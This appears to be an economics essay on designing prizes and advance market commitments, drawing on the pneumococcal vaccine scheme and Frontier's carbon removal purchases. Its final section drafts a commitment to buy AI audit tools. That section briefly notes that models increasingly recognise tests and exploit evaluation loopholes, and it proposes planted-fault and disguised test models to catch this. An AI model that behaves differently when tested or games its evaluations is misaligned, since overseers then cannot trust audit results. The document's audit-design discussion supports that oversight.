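A growing prize suits a funder who doesn't know what the work costs. If the true cost today is $1 million, the growing prize in the table attracts entrants within eight months, when it reaches about $1.3 million, whereas a fixed $3 million prize would pay $1.7 million more. If the cost is $40 million, the growing prize attracts entrants after four years and the fixed one after 4.7 years.

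But a team that has already finished may withhold its result while the prize grows. If the prize grows 50% a year, with the same 15% discount rate, waiting another year is more profitable unless the chance of a rival claiming the prize in that year is above 23%. This would be particularly bad for a safety tool, because the tool would exist but nobody could use it. Capping growth at 15% a year would remove the incentive to wait, though the work would then start after 3.6 years.

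A shrinking prize rewards speed, as DARPA's scoring rule did within a single week. The opening prize must be high enough to attract entrants, because if it shrinks as fast as costs and isn't worth entering for on the first day, it never will be. In the example, it would have to start above $20 million. Entrants would then have a strong reason to start immediately, but a $10 million contract would buy the same attempt for the same expected cost. The shrinking prize therefore makes sense mainly when the funder can't tell whom to hire.

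Stages help teams with little money. If each of the four stages costs a quarter of the total, a team that starts after 2.3 years needs $500,000 before the first payment instead of $2 million. If winners have to publish, a team that loses one stage can still compete in the next. The funder also learns from the first stage what the work actually costs. If somebody wins it in a week, the later stages are probably too generous. The rules can let the funder adjust any stage that hasn't opened, within limits announced at the start.

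### How many entrants to want

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, modelled a contest in which researchers compete to produce the most valuable innovation for a sponsor. Each researcher makes less effort as the number of contestants grows, so letting everybody in isn't the best policy. A textbook model shows how strong the effect can be. If a team's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total spending, each of *n* identical teams spends

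*V* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*².

Two teams competing for a $400,000 prize would spend $100,000 each, five would spend $64,000 each and ten would spend $36,000 each. If a serious attempt costs at least $50,000, a contest with five teams produces five serious attempts, while one with ten may produce none. But if AI agents cut the cost of a serious attempt to $5,000, the same prize can support nearly 80 teams. Cheaper research therefore weakens the case for limiting entry, as long as the organiser can afford to check the entries.

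The effect of extra competitors also depends on a contestant's skill. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* analysed 755 software contests with 2,775 randomly assigned contestants. Most people did worse when they faced more competitors, but the most skilled did better. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani found extra competitors most useful when nobody knew which approach would work. In that case, a funder could hold an open first round scored by a program, then pay for a final among five to ten teams. For a familiar engineering task, it could invite three capable teams from the start.

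A race to finish first can also harm quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein studied scientists competing to publish first, using a model and data from structural biology. They found that the most promising projects attracted the most competition, which made them the most rushed and lowest in quality. A safety prize can reduce the rush by keeping entry open for 60 days after the first tool passes, then awarding the prize to the best tool that has passed.

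### When to reveal progress

Organisers usually announce a winner immediately and give that entrant the whole prize. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) studied contests in which nobody knows whether a solution is possible. They found that changing only how the prize is divided, or only how successes are disclosed, doesn't improve on this design, but changing both can. Under some conditions, the best design is to hide all successes until the deadline and then divide the prize equally among everyone who succeeded.

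Suppose two teams think there is a 50% chance that some method of detecting deception can work. If it can, each team has a 50% chance of finding it in any six months. The prize is $1 million, and six months of work costs each team $90,000. In a public contest, if neither team has succeeded after six months, both know it and lower their estimate that the method can work to 20%. Another six months of work is then worth about $75,000 to each team, assuming they split the prize if both succeed. That is less than the $90,000 it would cost, so both give up.

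If the organiser hides successes and divides the prize, each team knows only about its own failure and puts the chance at 33%. Another six months is worth about $104,000 to each team, so both continue. If the organiser hid successes without dividing the prize, the value of continuing would drop to $62,500, because a team's rival might already have won.

Hidden sharing could keep a working safety tool secret for months, so it suits short deadlines and problems that researchers doubt can be solved. When researchers already believe a solution is possible and the result is urgent, the funder should announce success and pay the winner immediately.

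Milestone prizes are a middle option. *Designing Dynamic Contests* describes how they reveal to rivals what only the leading team knows. Rivals who hear that a team has built half of a working detector learn that the goal is realistic, but also that they are behind. The news is more likely to encourage them if they had doubted that the goal was possible, and if the winner has to share the method.

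### Whether it pays to pay later

Delaney argues that a funder with very high investment returns should prefer paying a prize later to making a grant now, and that the delay could easily more than double the value of the money. At 26% a year, for example, $1 million doubles in three years, so the funder could offer a $2 million prize instead of a $1 million grant.

The commenter's reply that entrants expect returns too matters more or less depending on how heavily they discount future money. An entrant who does the work now and discounts at 26% a year values the later $2 million at about $1 million, so nobody gains. One who discounts at 10% values it at $1.5 million, but a cash-poor team that discounts at 40% values it at only $730,000 and would prefer the grant. Small teams without savings probably discount at a rate closer to 40%, so a funder who wants them to enter may have to pay more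 to make up for the delay.

The reply is right about a delay between the work and the payment. It doesn't apply to a delay before the work begins, because entrants have spent nothing yet. If a team starts in year three and the funder pays soon afterwards, the team has little to discount. The funder keeps three years of returns and benefits from lower research costs, but gets the result three years later. It could get the same financial gain by keeping its money and making a grant in year three, so investment returns are a reason to delay spending but only sometimes a reason to choose a prize.

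A funder may not be able to earn these returns on money it has already promised. An investment that might double in three years can also lose half its value, so entrants would be foolish to rely on a prize fund invested that way. The funder can invest its other money as it likes, but it should keep the advertised prize in something safe, which will earn much less than 26%.

### When the size or the target is wrong

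If someone claims a prize within days, the funder has probably overpaid, most likely because its cost estimate was out of date. If costs fall fivefold each year, an estimate made six months before launch will be more than double the actual cost at launch. In the week before launch, the funder can spend 1% of the prize on running the best available agents on the problem. If they solve it, the funder has its result for 1% of the prize and can set a harder target.

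If nobody attempts a prize, the funder loses little money but wastes the time it had to get the result. Letting teams register for free, and asking what they expect to spend, would show early whether anyone is interested. If 30 teams register and all expect to spend more than they could win, the prize is too small. If none register, teams may not have heard of the prize or may not trust the funder to pay. Any later increases should follow a schedule published at the start, because raising the prize whenever entries are scarce gives teams a reason to wait.

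The target may also become obsolete before anyone reaches it. If the chance of that is 30% each year, the $4 million prize in the first example has a 44% chance of still being relevant when work starts after 2.3 years. The $1 million prize has a 21% chance, because work starts after 4.3 years. This is another reason to offer a larger prize, or to choose a target that will stay relevant longer. For instance, the criterion for a backdoor detector could specify the open models most widely used on the day of the test instead of models that exist now.

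The rules can also require a yearly review at which independent judges may close the prize if the target has become useless. The risk of closure would keep teams away unless they had some protection once they started work. The funder could promise to repay up to $200,000 of documented costs per team, for at most five teams, and set aside $1 million for this.

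## How advance market commitments have worked for vaccines and carbon removal

A company that builds a factory to make vaccines for poor countries can lose money even if the vaccine works. It usually has only one large buyer, an aid agency. Once the factory is running, the company would rather accept a low price than leave it idle, so the agency can bargain the price down towards the cost of making each dose. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A company that anticipates this problem will build a factory that is too small, or won't build one at all.

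Suppose a factory costs $80 million, and the doses it makes are worth $120 million more to the agency than they cost to produce. Building it would create a net gain of $40 million. But if the company expects the two sides to split the $120 million equally once the factory is built, it won't build, because it would receive $60 million and lose $20 million. A price that gave the company $100 million would leave both sides better off, but the agency can't credibly promise to pay it, because once the factory exists the agency could get the same doses for less. An AMC solves this problem by committing the money before the company invests.

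Kremer, Levin and Snyder formalized this argument in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020; journal version 2022). In their model, *c* is the cost of making a dose, *κ* is the cost per dose of building capacity, and *β* is the company's share of the gains from bargaining. The efficient capacity is the number of doses the donor would buy at a price of *c* + *κ*. Without an AMC, the company builds only enough capacity for the number the donor would buy at *c* + *κ*/*β*. If the two sides split the gains equally (*β* = 1/2), the company acts as if capacity cost twice as much as it does.

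The donor also has to give up control of the money. In the model, an AMC has no effect on investment if unspent funds return to the donor, because the donor then has as much reason to bargain hard as it would without the AMC.

### How the pneumococcal commitment worked

The first AMC was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, by the World Health Organization's 2007 estimate. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, and Gavi, the partnership that finances vaccines for poor countries and ran the scheme, describe how it worked:

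1. In 2007 Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. The World Bank held their payments and passed them to Gavi.
2. A target product profile set the minimum standard for a vaccine, including the strains it had to cover and its packaging. An independent assessment committee decided whether each vaccine met it.
3. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, invited offers from manufacturers. Each winning manufacturer signed a contract to supply a share of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. This was the tail price.
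4. The manufacturer earned the same share of the $1.5 billion. For example, a promise of 50 million doses a year earned a quarter of the fund, or $375 million, as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses.
5. Countries chose whether to order the vaccine. Gavi paid most of the base price, and the poorest countries contributed $0.20 a dose.

A manufacturer therefore received $7 for its early doses and at most $3.50 for the rest. Over a full ten-year contract, the subsidy averaged only $0.75 a dose. Most of the money came from Gavi and the recipient countries, which paid more than $3 billion at the base price for the 1.16 billion doses received by the end of 2020.

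The share rule in the fourth step replaced a simpler plan to pay a subsidy on every dose until the fund ran out. Under that plan, a sole supplier would have collected the whole $1.5 billion in 8.6 years if it made 50 million doses a year, or in 4.3 years if it made 100 million. If the fund earned interest, the slower supplier would have lost nothing by waiting. Kremer and colleagues show that such a fund gives a monopoly no extra reason to build capacity. Under the share rule, doubling the promised supply from 50 million to 100 million doses doubled the subsidy to $750 million. All three economists sat on the expert group that recommended the change, so they are partly assessing their own work.

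### Doses, prices and lives

The best source on the results is the final evaluation by the consultancy Dalberg, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). Supply of the pneumococcal vaccine grew from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million a year from 2016, and 60 of the 73 eligible countries introduced it. Gavi reports that the vaccine had reached more than 215 million children by the end of 2019.

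| Manufacturer | Subsidy allocated | Lowest price per dose by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $698 million | $2.90 |
| GSK | $540 million | $3.05 |
| Serum Institute of India | $75 million | $2.00 |

The donors agreed to spend the remaining $200 million or so on Covid-19 vaccines and Gavi's pneumococcal programme.

Estimates of the lives saved have fallen over time. The scheme originally aimed to prevent 7 million child deaths by 2030, according to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2020). Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015) put the figure at just over 3 million, mainly because researchers had lowered their estimates of how many children the disease kills. Dalberg's range is 1.4 million to 2.6 million. Kremer and colleagues estimate 700,000 for the scheme's first decade. All these figures measure the effect of vaccinating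 children, but they don't show how many of those children would have gone without the vaccine if there had been no AMC.

The scheme didn't prevent shortages. Almost every country that wanted to introduce the vaccine in 2012 or 2013 had to wait, partly because there weren't enough doses, and Bangladesh and Nigeria waited more than a year. GSK had production problems in 2013, but the scheme's managers also caused some of the delay. UNICEF held back part of the fund to attract a third manufacturer, and Boston Consulting Group concluded that GSK and Pfizer expanded less aggressively as a result.

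The AMC guaranteed a price but very few sales, so manufacturers still carried much of the risk that countries wouldn't order. GSK and Pfizer told Gavi's evaluators that official forecasts overestimated demand and that they had paid to store doses nobody had yet ordered. The AMC's effect on investment therefore depended on demand forecasts, and both companies had stopped trusting the official ones and come to rely on their own.

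### Products close to market and products far from it

When the scheme began, a vaccine for the strains common in rich countries was already on sale, and vaccines suited to poor countries were in late clinical trials. Kremer and colleagues call this a technologically close target. Manufacturers had already paid for most of the research, so the AMC was mainly needed to get them to build enough capacity. A malaria vaccine was a distant target when Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004. For distant targets, the money also has to make the research worthwhile.

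Research costs the same however many doses a company later sells, so for a distant product the size of the fund matters more than the rule for sharing it. Even the simple subsidy that fails to enlarge a monopoly's factory can persuade a company to develop a product. Let *R* be the cost of the research and *π* the profit the company would expect from the finished product without an AMC. In the model of Kremer and colleagues, the fund *F* must satisfy

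*F* ≥ (*R* − *π*) ÷ *β*.

If the research costs $500 million, the expected profit is $200 million and the two sides split gains equally, the fund must be at least $600 million. That is twice the $300 million shortfall, because the donor recovers half of the subsidy's value when it bargains over the price.

Products that are years away are also hard to specify. A company might skip the research and offer something useless that technically meets the target product profile. The donor ought to refuse it, but the money is locked in the fund, and both sides can gain by agreeing to the sale and splitting the money it releases. The company would then get the same share of the fund whether or not it did the research, so the fund would give it no reason to do any.

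Kremer and colleagues' solution is to make the recipient country pay a small part of the price, a copayment they call a "kill switch". A country won't spend even a few cents on a useless vaccine, so no sale takes place and the fund pays nothing. This works only if the country can recognise a useless product and has to spend its own money.

A product years from market can even cost the donor less than one that is nearly ready. When a product is nearly ready, the manufacturer knows its production costs and the donor doesn't. To be sure of getting enough doses, the donor may have to offer a price that would satisfy a high-cost manufacturer, and so overpay a low-cost one. Years earlier, neither side knows what production will cost, so the manufacturer has no such advantage. The donor prefers the more distant product if avoiding this overpayment saves more than the extra it must pay for research.

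Political pressure tends to favour close targets. Kremer and colleagues point out that companies with nearly finished products lobby harder, and that politicians want successes while still in office. They suggest launching several AMCs together, some for quick results and others for distant targets.

The pneumococcal scheme therefore provides little evidence on whether an AMC can bring about a product that doesn't yet exist, and most of the tools that AI safety funders want don't exist yet. The closest test was the Serum Institute's vaccine, which was at an early stage in 2010. Technical and regulatory problems delayed it by five years, to 2020. The Gates Foundation had also given the company a grant. The five manufacturers that Gavi's evaluators interviewed said that the AMC hadn't noticeably sped up their research on new vaccines. It did encourage a smaller innovation, a four-dose vial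 that is cheaper to transport and store. One company said it wouldn't have developed its vial without the AMC.

### Did the commitment make the difference?

Critics' most serious objection is that the vaccines would have been supplied without the AMC. Gavi decided in 2006 to offer pneumococcal vaccine, before the donors made their pledge, and GSK and Pfizer had planned some of their new capacity before the scheme started. Defenders argue that the AMC increased capacity and sped up supply. GSK said it gave the company the confidence to invest $400 million in production, and Boston Consulting Group concluded that both companies expanded further because of it. The companies had reason to praise the scheme, having received more than $500 million each, but the growth in supply is consistent with what they said.

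Economists can't observe how the pneumococcal vaccine would have spread without an AMC, so they have compared it with other vaccines. Over much the same period, Gavi supported a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, without an AMC. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. Kremer and colleagues calculated that if pneumococcal coverage had grown at the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have been vaccinated against pneumococcus and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

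This comparison probably overstates the AMC's effect. Rotavirus vaccine was in short supply, which Kremer and colleagues take as a sign that the AMC had done more to expand pneumococcal capacity. But Gavi's evaluators found that the same shortage led some countries to introduce the pneumococcal vaccine first, so the two programmes weren't independent. The World Health Organization had also recommended pneumococcal vaccine for all countries in 2007, and campaigners had spent years making the case for it. The AMC was supposed to influence national officials' decisions through stable prices, but most of those officials had never heard of it.

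Kremer and colleagues accept that they lack a valid comparison, but argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective that even a small chance of speeding it up would justify the scheme. Whether it would depends on how small the chance is. If the AMC caused the entire difference from rotavirus vaccine, its $1.31 billion subsidy bought each extra year of healthy life for about $110, not counting the doses themselves. If it caused a tenth of the difference, the figure rises to about $1,100, which is more than a year's income per person in the poorest recipient countries. The scheme looks excellent at $110 and unremarkable at $1,100, and the evidence doesn't settle which figure is closer to the truth.

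Critics have also argued that $3.50 was too much, because it exceeded the cost of making a dose. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be judged against the lowest one at which companies would take part, which can be higher than the production cost. A company has to recover its investment in capacity, and may fear that richer countries will demand the low price too. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose. Kremer and colleagues calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price, although the exact figure depends on what else the savings would have bought.

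That is a good reason to err on the generous side when launching a scheme, but it doesn't show that $3.50 was necessary. Both companies kept supplying after their prices fell, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one would probably have accepted less from the start. A price 50 cents lower would have saved $580 million on 1.16 billion doses.

Competition did little to bring prices down, because only two companies took part for most of the decade. MSF had argued in 2007 for using the money to help other manufacturers develop vaccines, so that competition would lower the price. The subsidy rule didn't help lower prices either, because a company's total subsidy depended on how many doses it promised. A company that cut its price received the same total sooner.

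Attracting more manufacturers would also have had drawbacks. The money UNICEF reserved for a third company contributed to the early shortages, and when a product is still years away, having to share a fund with later entrants weakens the incentive to be first. Gavi's evaluators concluded that the scheme never had a clear priority between expanding production and encouraging new vaccines, and may have achieved less of both.

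### Frontier's promise to buy carbon removal

Frontier applies the idea to technologies that take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently. Companies including Stripe, Shopify and Google's parent, Alphabet, launched it in 2022 with $925 million. Carbon removal has a more basic problem than hold-up, because nobody needs to buy it. The whole world shares the benefit of a tonne removed, so a company could build a working plant and have no customers.

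Frontier buys carbon removal in two ways. A prepurchase, typically $250,000 to $1.5 million, is push funding that goes to a young company before it has removed any carbon. Frontier explains to applicants that an offtake agreement, typically $10 million to $50 million, is a promise to pay an agreed price for each tonne if and when the company delivers it. Although this pull funding arrives only on delivery, a supplier can show the contract to investors when it raises money for a plant.

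Vaulted Deep, which injects carbon-rich waste deep underground, has gone through both stages. Frontier's buyers became its first customers in 2023, when they prepurchased 1,666 tonnes of carbon removal. After Vaulted delivered all of it, the buyers agreed to pay $58.3 million for another 152,480 tonnes between 2024 and 2027, according to Bioenergy Insight's *Frontier facilitates $58.3m biomass carbon removal and storage deal with Vaulted Deep*. That is about $380 a tonne. The contract includes options to buy more from future projects at lower prices, which partly serve the purpose of a tail price.

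The vaccine scheme offered the same terms to every manufacturer that met its standard. Frontier's staff, who have examined more than 500 companies, choose suppliers and agree a price with each one. This makes sense while methods differ so much in cost and maturity, but the funder again has to pick likely winners, and avoiding that is one of the attractions of an AMC.

By October 2026, the buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tonnes, at an average of $370 a tonne. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5%, according to Frontier's *Progress*, more than two thirds of it since November 2025. At that pace, delivering the rest would take about 25 years, so fulfilling the contracts depends on plants that don't exist yet.

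A low share is normal at this stage, because many contracts don't start for years. Stockholm Exergi, a Swedish energy company, is due to begin removing carbon in 2028 under its $48.6 million agreement (Frontier, 2024). The American startup Arbor expects to open the plant for its $41 million contract the same year, according to Latitude Media. Latitude Media also reported that suppliers across the industry had delivered only about 2.5% of the tonnes they had sold. Frontier warns that some deliveries may never happen. Buyers would then keep the money promised under an offtake, but they would have lost several years.

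It's too early to say how much difference Frontier has made. According to Frontier, by 2024 its buyers had been the first customer for 26 of the 33 companies with prepurchases, which suggests that it was paying for carbon removal nobody else would buy. More than 350 other companies have started buying carbon removal since 2022, but they might have done so without Frontier's example. Frontier has published more data than most funders, but it hasn't had outside evaluations comparable to Gavi's.

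In June 2026 the buyers, who now include Anthropic, added $915 million, bringing the total commitment to $1.8 billion. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) sets out a narrower strategy of about 10 to 15 large bets, with contracts of eight to ten years running as late as 2040. Removing a billion tonnes a year would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Only governments could create demand on that scale, so each new deal must have a plausible route to public funding or regulation by the time the contract ends. Vaccine manufacturers faced less risk of losing demand when their subsidy ran out, because Gavi was already committed to buying vaccines after that point.

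### Checking what the money buys

| | Pneumococcal vaccine | Carbon removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of payment | A dose that a country has ordered | A tonne of carbon dioxide removed |
| Standard | One target product profile for all manufacturers | Terms in each contract, with published rules for some methods |
| Who checks | Independent committee and the World Health Organization | Outside registries that verify removal |
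| When the main check happens | Before the vaccine qualifies | With each delivery |
| Who can reject a poor product | The countries that would use it | The buyers, relying on the measurements |

The hardest check in the vaccine scheme was deciding whether to approve a vaccine, and the committee could do this once for each vaccine. After that, UNICEF only had to count doses and make sure that manufacturers kept to the approved product. Researchers could later see whether the vaccine worked. In Kenya, for example, severe infections from the strains in GSK's vaccine fell by more than 90% among children under five.

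Every delivery of carbon removal needs checking, and the price Frontier's buyers pay includes that work. The agreement with the carbon removal company Heirloom, for instance, covers measurement, reporting and verification as well as the removal. When Frontier started, no outside registry had rules for permanent removal. Registries have since verified deliveries from all the main methods, so the early money also helped pay for a way to check the product.

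Some carbon removal methods are still much harder to check than others. A company that pumps waste underground can weigh it first, but one that adds alkaline minerals to seawater has to rely partly on computer models to estimate how much carbon dioxide the ocean then absorbs. If a model's estimate is a quarter too high, a buyer who thinks it is paying $370 a tonne is paying about $460. The buyer would have no way of noticing, because it never uses the carbon it pays to remove. A health ministry, by contrast, can see whether a vaccine protects its patients and stop ordering it if it doesn't.

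## Drafting a purchase commitment for a future AI safety product

A company that buys an audit of its AI model can check any fault the auditor reports by reproducing the behaviour, but it can't tell what the audit missed. It therefore knows more about its purchase than a buyer of carbon removal does, but less than a health ministry that can measure a fall in infections. An advance market commitment for AI safety has to supply the missing information through tests, so drafting one starts with finding a product that one party can test and another would buy.

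### Choosing the product and its buyers

| Product | Likely buyers | Would a specification last two years? | Is ordinary demand enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for auditing models | AI developers, companies that deploy their models, insurers | Yes, if the test cases can change | Not yet, though laws may change that |
| Interpretability software | Safety researchers, mostly at AI developers | Probably not | Developers can build their own, and outsiders have little money |
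| Devices that restrict a data centre to inference | Governments and developers that have agreed to limit training | Yes | No, until there is an agreement |

Audits already have some buyers. AI companies mostly test their own models or choose who tests them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, has founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, business customers and insurers could push developers towards audits even without a law.

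In a similar case, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. But AI developers have less reason to pay than boiler owners did, because a boiler explosion wrecks the owner's premises, while much of the harm from a faulty model would fall on other people.

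Governments may also create demand through regulation. Illinois, for example, will require large AI developers to have independent audits from 2028. A developer can satisfy such a law with the cheapest auditor it allows, so an advance market commitment would still be useful if it paid only for better tools. Government agencies may not be reliable customers themselves, however. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, warns that political support for the UK's AI safety infrastructure has weakened and could disappear quickly.

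Interpretability software is a poor candidate for a purchase commitment because the methods go out of date. Delaney's example is the decline of sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into features that people can read. A four-year commitment to buy software based on them could have left a funder subsidising something few researchers wanted. Since copies are free to make, a funder could more simply offer a prize for a useful program and require the winner to release it openly.

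Inference-only devices are the closest of the three to vaccines, because a manufacturer with only a few possible customers would face the same hold-up problem. Demand may also appear suddenly. *Akash's Shortform* quotes a statement in which Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Until developers make such an agreement, a subsidy on each sale achieves nothing, because there are no sales. A funder would do better to order 500 devices outright, on condition that they pass an independent test, and store them until they are needed.

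A commenter on Pathways AI suspects that AMCs work best for products that are technologically easy but commercially unattractive, or that need large-scale production to become cheap. Audit tools fit that description less well than the devices, but the tools already have buyers, so they are the better choice for a commitment that pays per sale.

### How an audit tool differs from a vaccine

The pneumococcal scheme tied each manufacturer's subsidy to the supply it promised, because more doses required bigger factories. Copying an audit tool costs almost nothing, so the fund can pay for each audit as it happens. Most of the money has to repay the tool's development cost.

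Audits still need people, though. In a pilot with Google, evaluators could test one of the company's models without seeing the model or showing Google the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the extra computing cost was estimated at under 5%, and that the main expense was the human work of drafting legal agreements and reviewing code. A shortage of lawyers and code reviewers could therefore limit the supply of audits, just as a lack of factory capacity limits the supply of vaccine.

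The main buyers are a handful of developers that could write their own tools and sell them to others. They also control access to their models, so a supplier can't make a sale without their help. Their interests are more mixed than those of a health ministry, which wants a vaccine that works, because a company about to release a model may prefer an audit that finds no problems.

The threat also changes faster than a contract can. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A tool that works in 2027 may fail in 2028 because the models have learned to recognise it.

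### A sample term sheet

| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Fund | $100 million in cash, held by an outside trustee |
| Product | A tool that audits one version of an AI model for hidden or dangerous behaviour |
| Price | $100,000 per audit: $20,000 from the buyer and $80,000 from the fund |
| Quantity | The first 1,250 qualifying audits, with at most 150 for any one buyer |
| Tail price | At most $25,000 per audit for the next three years |
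| Adjudicators | Five people with no ties to the funder, suppliers or buyers |
| End date | A tool must qualify within two years; subsidies end four years after the first one does |
| Revision | New test cases every six months; one price review, after 750 audits |
| Unspent money | Goes to a charity named in the contract |

At $80,000 per audit, the $100 million fund pays for 1,250 audits, and buyers add another $25 million. If ten developers each released five models a year and had each one audited once, the scheme would spend $16 million on 200 audits in four years. To reach 1,250, it would also have to cover the versions that banks, hospitals and other companies adapt for their own use. The funder should count the likely buyers before fixing the quantity, because suppliers will make the same count.

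### What the tool has to do

The target product profile should fix the way the adjudicators test a tool but let them change the test cases. It could require a tool to meet five conditions:

1. It finds the fault in at least 80 of 100 models in which three unconnected groups have planted faults.
2. It raises no more than two false alarms on 100 clean models.
3. It gives instructions for reproducing every behaviour it reports.
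4. It works without giving the auditor a copy of the model's parameters.
5. It finishes within ten working days.

Some of the planted models should behave well whenever they detect a test, since real models may increasingly do the same. The profile could also name a level of rigour from an outside standard, so that buyers can compare these audits with others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that could serve this purpose.

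The fourth condition doesn't prescribe a technique, because there are still several candidates. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, covers sealed computing hardware, mathematical proofs that confirm a claim about a model without revealing anything else about it, and rerunning computations to check them. A profile that required one of these would exclude suppliers who had found a better technique.

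### Price and quantity

Suppose it costs $30 million to develop the tool, each company that tries has a 50% chance of success, and each audit then costs the supplier $15,000. A supplier earns $85,000 per subsidised audit, or about $106 million if it sells all 1,250. If *n* companies try and the successful ones share the sales equally, each can expect

$106 million × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) ÷ *n*.

That comes to $53 million for one company, $40 million each for two, $31 million each for three and $25 million each for four. Three companies should therefore enter, which gives an 88% chance that at least one succeeds.

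If the funder halved the fund to $50 million, no company would enter, because even one with no competitors could expect only $27 million, less than its development costs. Another commenter on Pathways AI calls the need for a very large reward the main drawback of AMCs. A funder with $50 million would be better off choosing a cheaper product or paying part of the development cost through grants.

### Making buyers pay part of the price

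The copayment is meant to work like the kill switch in the vaccine model, but $20,000 is a weak test when the buyer is a company with billions of dollars in revenue. If an audit also takes 100 hours of work by the buyer's lawyers and engineers at $200 an hour, the total cost to the buyer is $40,000. This cost deters useful audits as well as pointless ones.

A dishonest buyer and supplier could also get round the copayment. Suppose the supplier spends $1,000 on a sham audit and secretly returns $30,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes $10,000, the supplier makes $69,000, and the fund loses $80,000. The contract should ban rebates, require both sides to disclose their other dealings with each other, and let the trustee recover several times the subsidy from anyone who cheats.

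A harder problem is that a copayment from the developer would undermine the independent financing of audits that *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* calls for. An auditor that depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The best solution is for someone who relies on the result, such as an insurer or a bank that wants to use the model, to pay the $20,000. If the developer does pay, the adjudicators should choose which qualified supplier carries out the audit. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse could make this choice if it is built.

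### Adjudicators who keep testing

Unlike the vaccine committee, audit adjudicators must keep testing a product after they approve it, since a supplier can cut corners after it qualifies and the models keep changing. They could send each supplier 40 models a year, each with one planted fault and disguised as an ordinary customer's model, and suspend any tool that finds fewer than 28 of the faults. A tool that catches 80% of such faults would pass about 96% of the time, while one that catches 50% would pass less than 1% of the time.

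The trustee should pay the adjudicators a fixed fee that doesn't depend on how many tools they approve, and the funder shouldn't be able to dismiss them. At 4% a year, $100 million in safe investments would earn $4 million in the first year to pay for their fees and test models. Unspent money, like forfeited deposits, should go to a charity so that the funder gains nothing when the adjudicators reject a tool.

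### The tail price and the end date

Once the subsidy has run out, the buyer pays up to $25,000 instead of $20,000, so demand shouldn't collapse. The supplier still earns $10,000 per audit at the assumed cost. A lower tail price would help buyers at first, but an audit tool needs regular updates, and a supplier with no future profit would let it go out of date.

A supplier that goes out of business can't meet a requirement to supply the tool for three years, so each supplier should deposit its source code and instructions with a third party, which releases them to the buyers if the supplier stops maintaining the tool. This would have helped a vaccine buyer much less, because the buyer couldn't have made doses without a factory.

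Changing the test cases every six months keeps the profile up to date but makes suppliers' income less certain. A company could spend $30 million on development, qualify, and then fail a harder test before selling much. One compromise would let a tool that passes keep its subsidy for 12 months, unless it fails the disguised tests. At about 310 audits a year, a sole supplier would earn $26 million in that time, most of what it spent. The adjudicators could change the kinds of fault in the test but not raise the pass mark.

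### A poor tool

If no tool meets the profile, the fund pays nothing. If a tool meets it but is useless in practice, buyers should stop ordering. If ten buyers each tried it on five models before giving up, the buyers would lose $1 million in total, and the fund would lose $4 million and keep its other $96 million.

The copayment doesn't stop developers from buying a weak tool to reassure their customers, and they could keep buying it until the $100 million ran out. Only the disguised test models and the independent choice of supplier guard against this, so a funder who can't arrange both shouldn't launch the scheme.

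### Much cheaper audits

Suppose AI cuts the cost of an audit from $15,000 to $1,000 soon after the contract begins. Without a price review, suppliers would make an extra $17.5 million over 1,250 audits. If a review after 750 audits lowers the price to $10,000 and the fund pays the same share as before, the last 500 audits would cost the fund $4 million instead of $40 million. The tail price could fall to $2,500 at the same time. The fund could spend the $36 million saved on more audits or a harder version of the product.

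Companies would take the review into account before entering. If they were sure that costs would fall this far, a sole entrant could expect $39 million, but two would expect just under $30 million each, so only one would enter. The same progress would probably make the tool cheaper to develop, which may reduce this problem. At a development cost of $20 million, three companies would enter again. The contract should state the lowest price the review can set, so that suppliers can make this calculation in advance.

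The cost may not fall that far anyway. If $10,000 of the original $15,000 goes to lawyers and code reviewers, free computing would cut the total by only a third. A funder could reduce the rest by publishing a standard access agreement before the scheme opens, so that buyers and suppliers don't have to negotiate their own.

### Developers that build their own tools

A developer with good engineers might audit its own models for $5,000 each instead of paying an outsider $20,000. It is free to do so, but the fund shouldn't pay for a company to inspect itself. If developers that account for half of the expected audits do this, sales fall to 625. This is as bad for suppliers as halving the fund, and again none of them enter the market.

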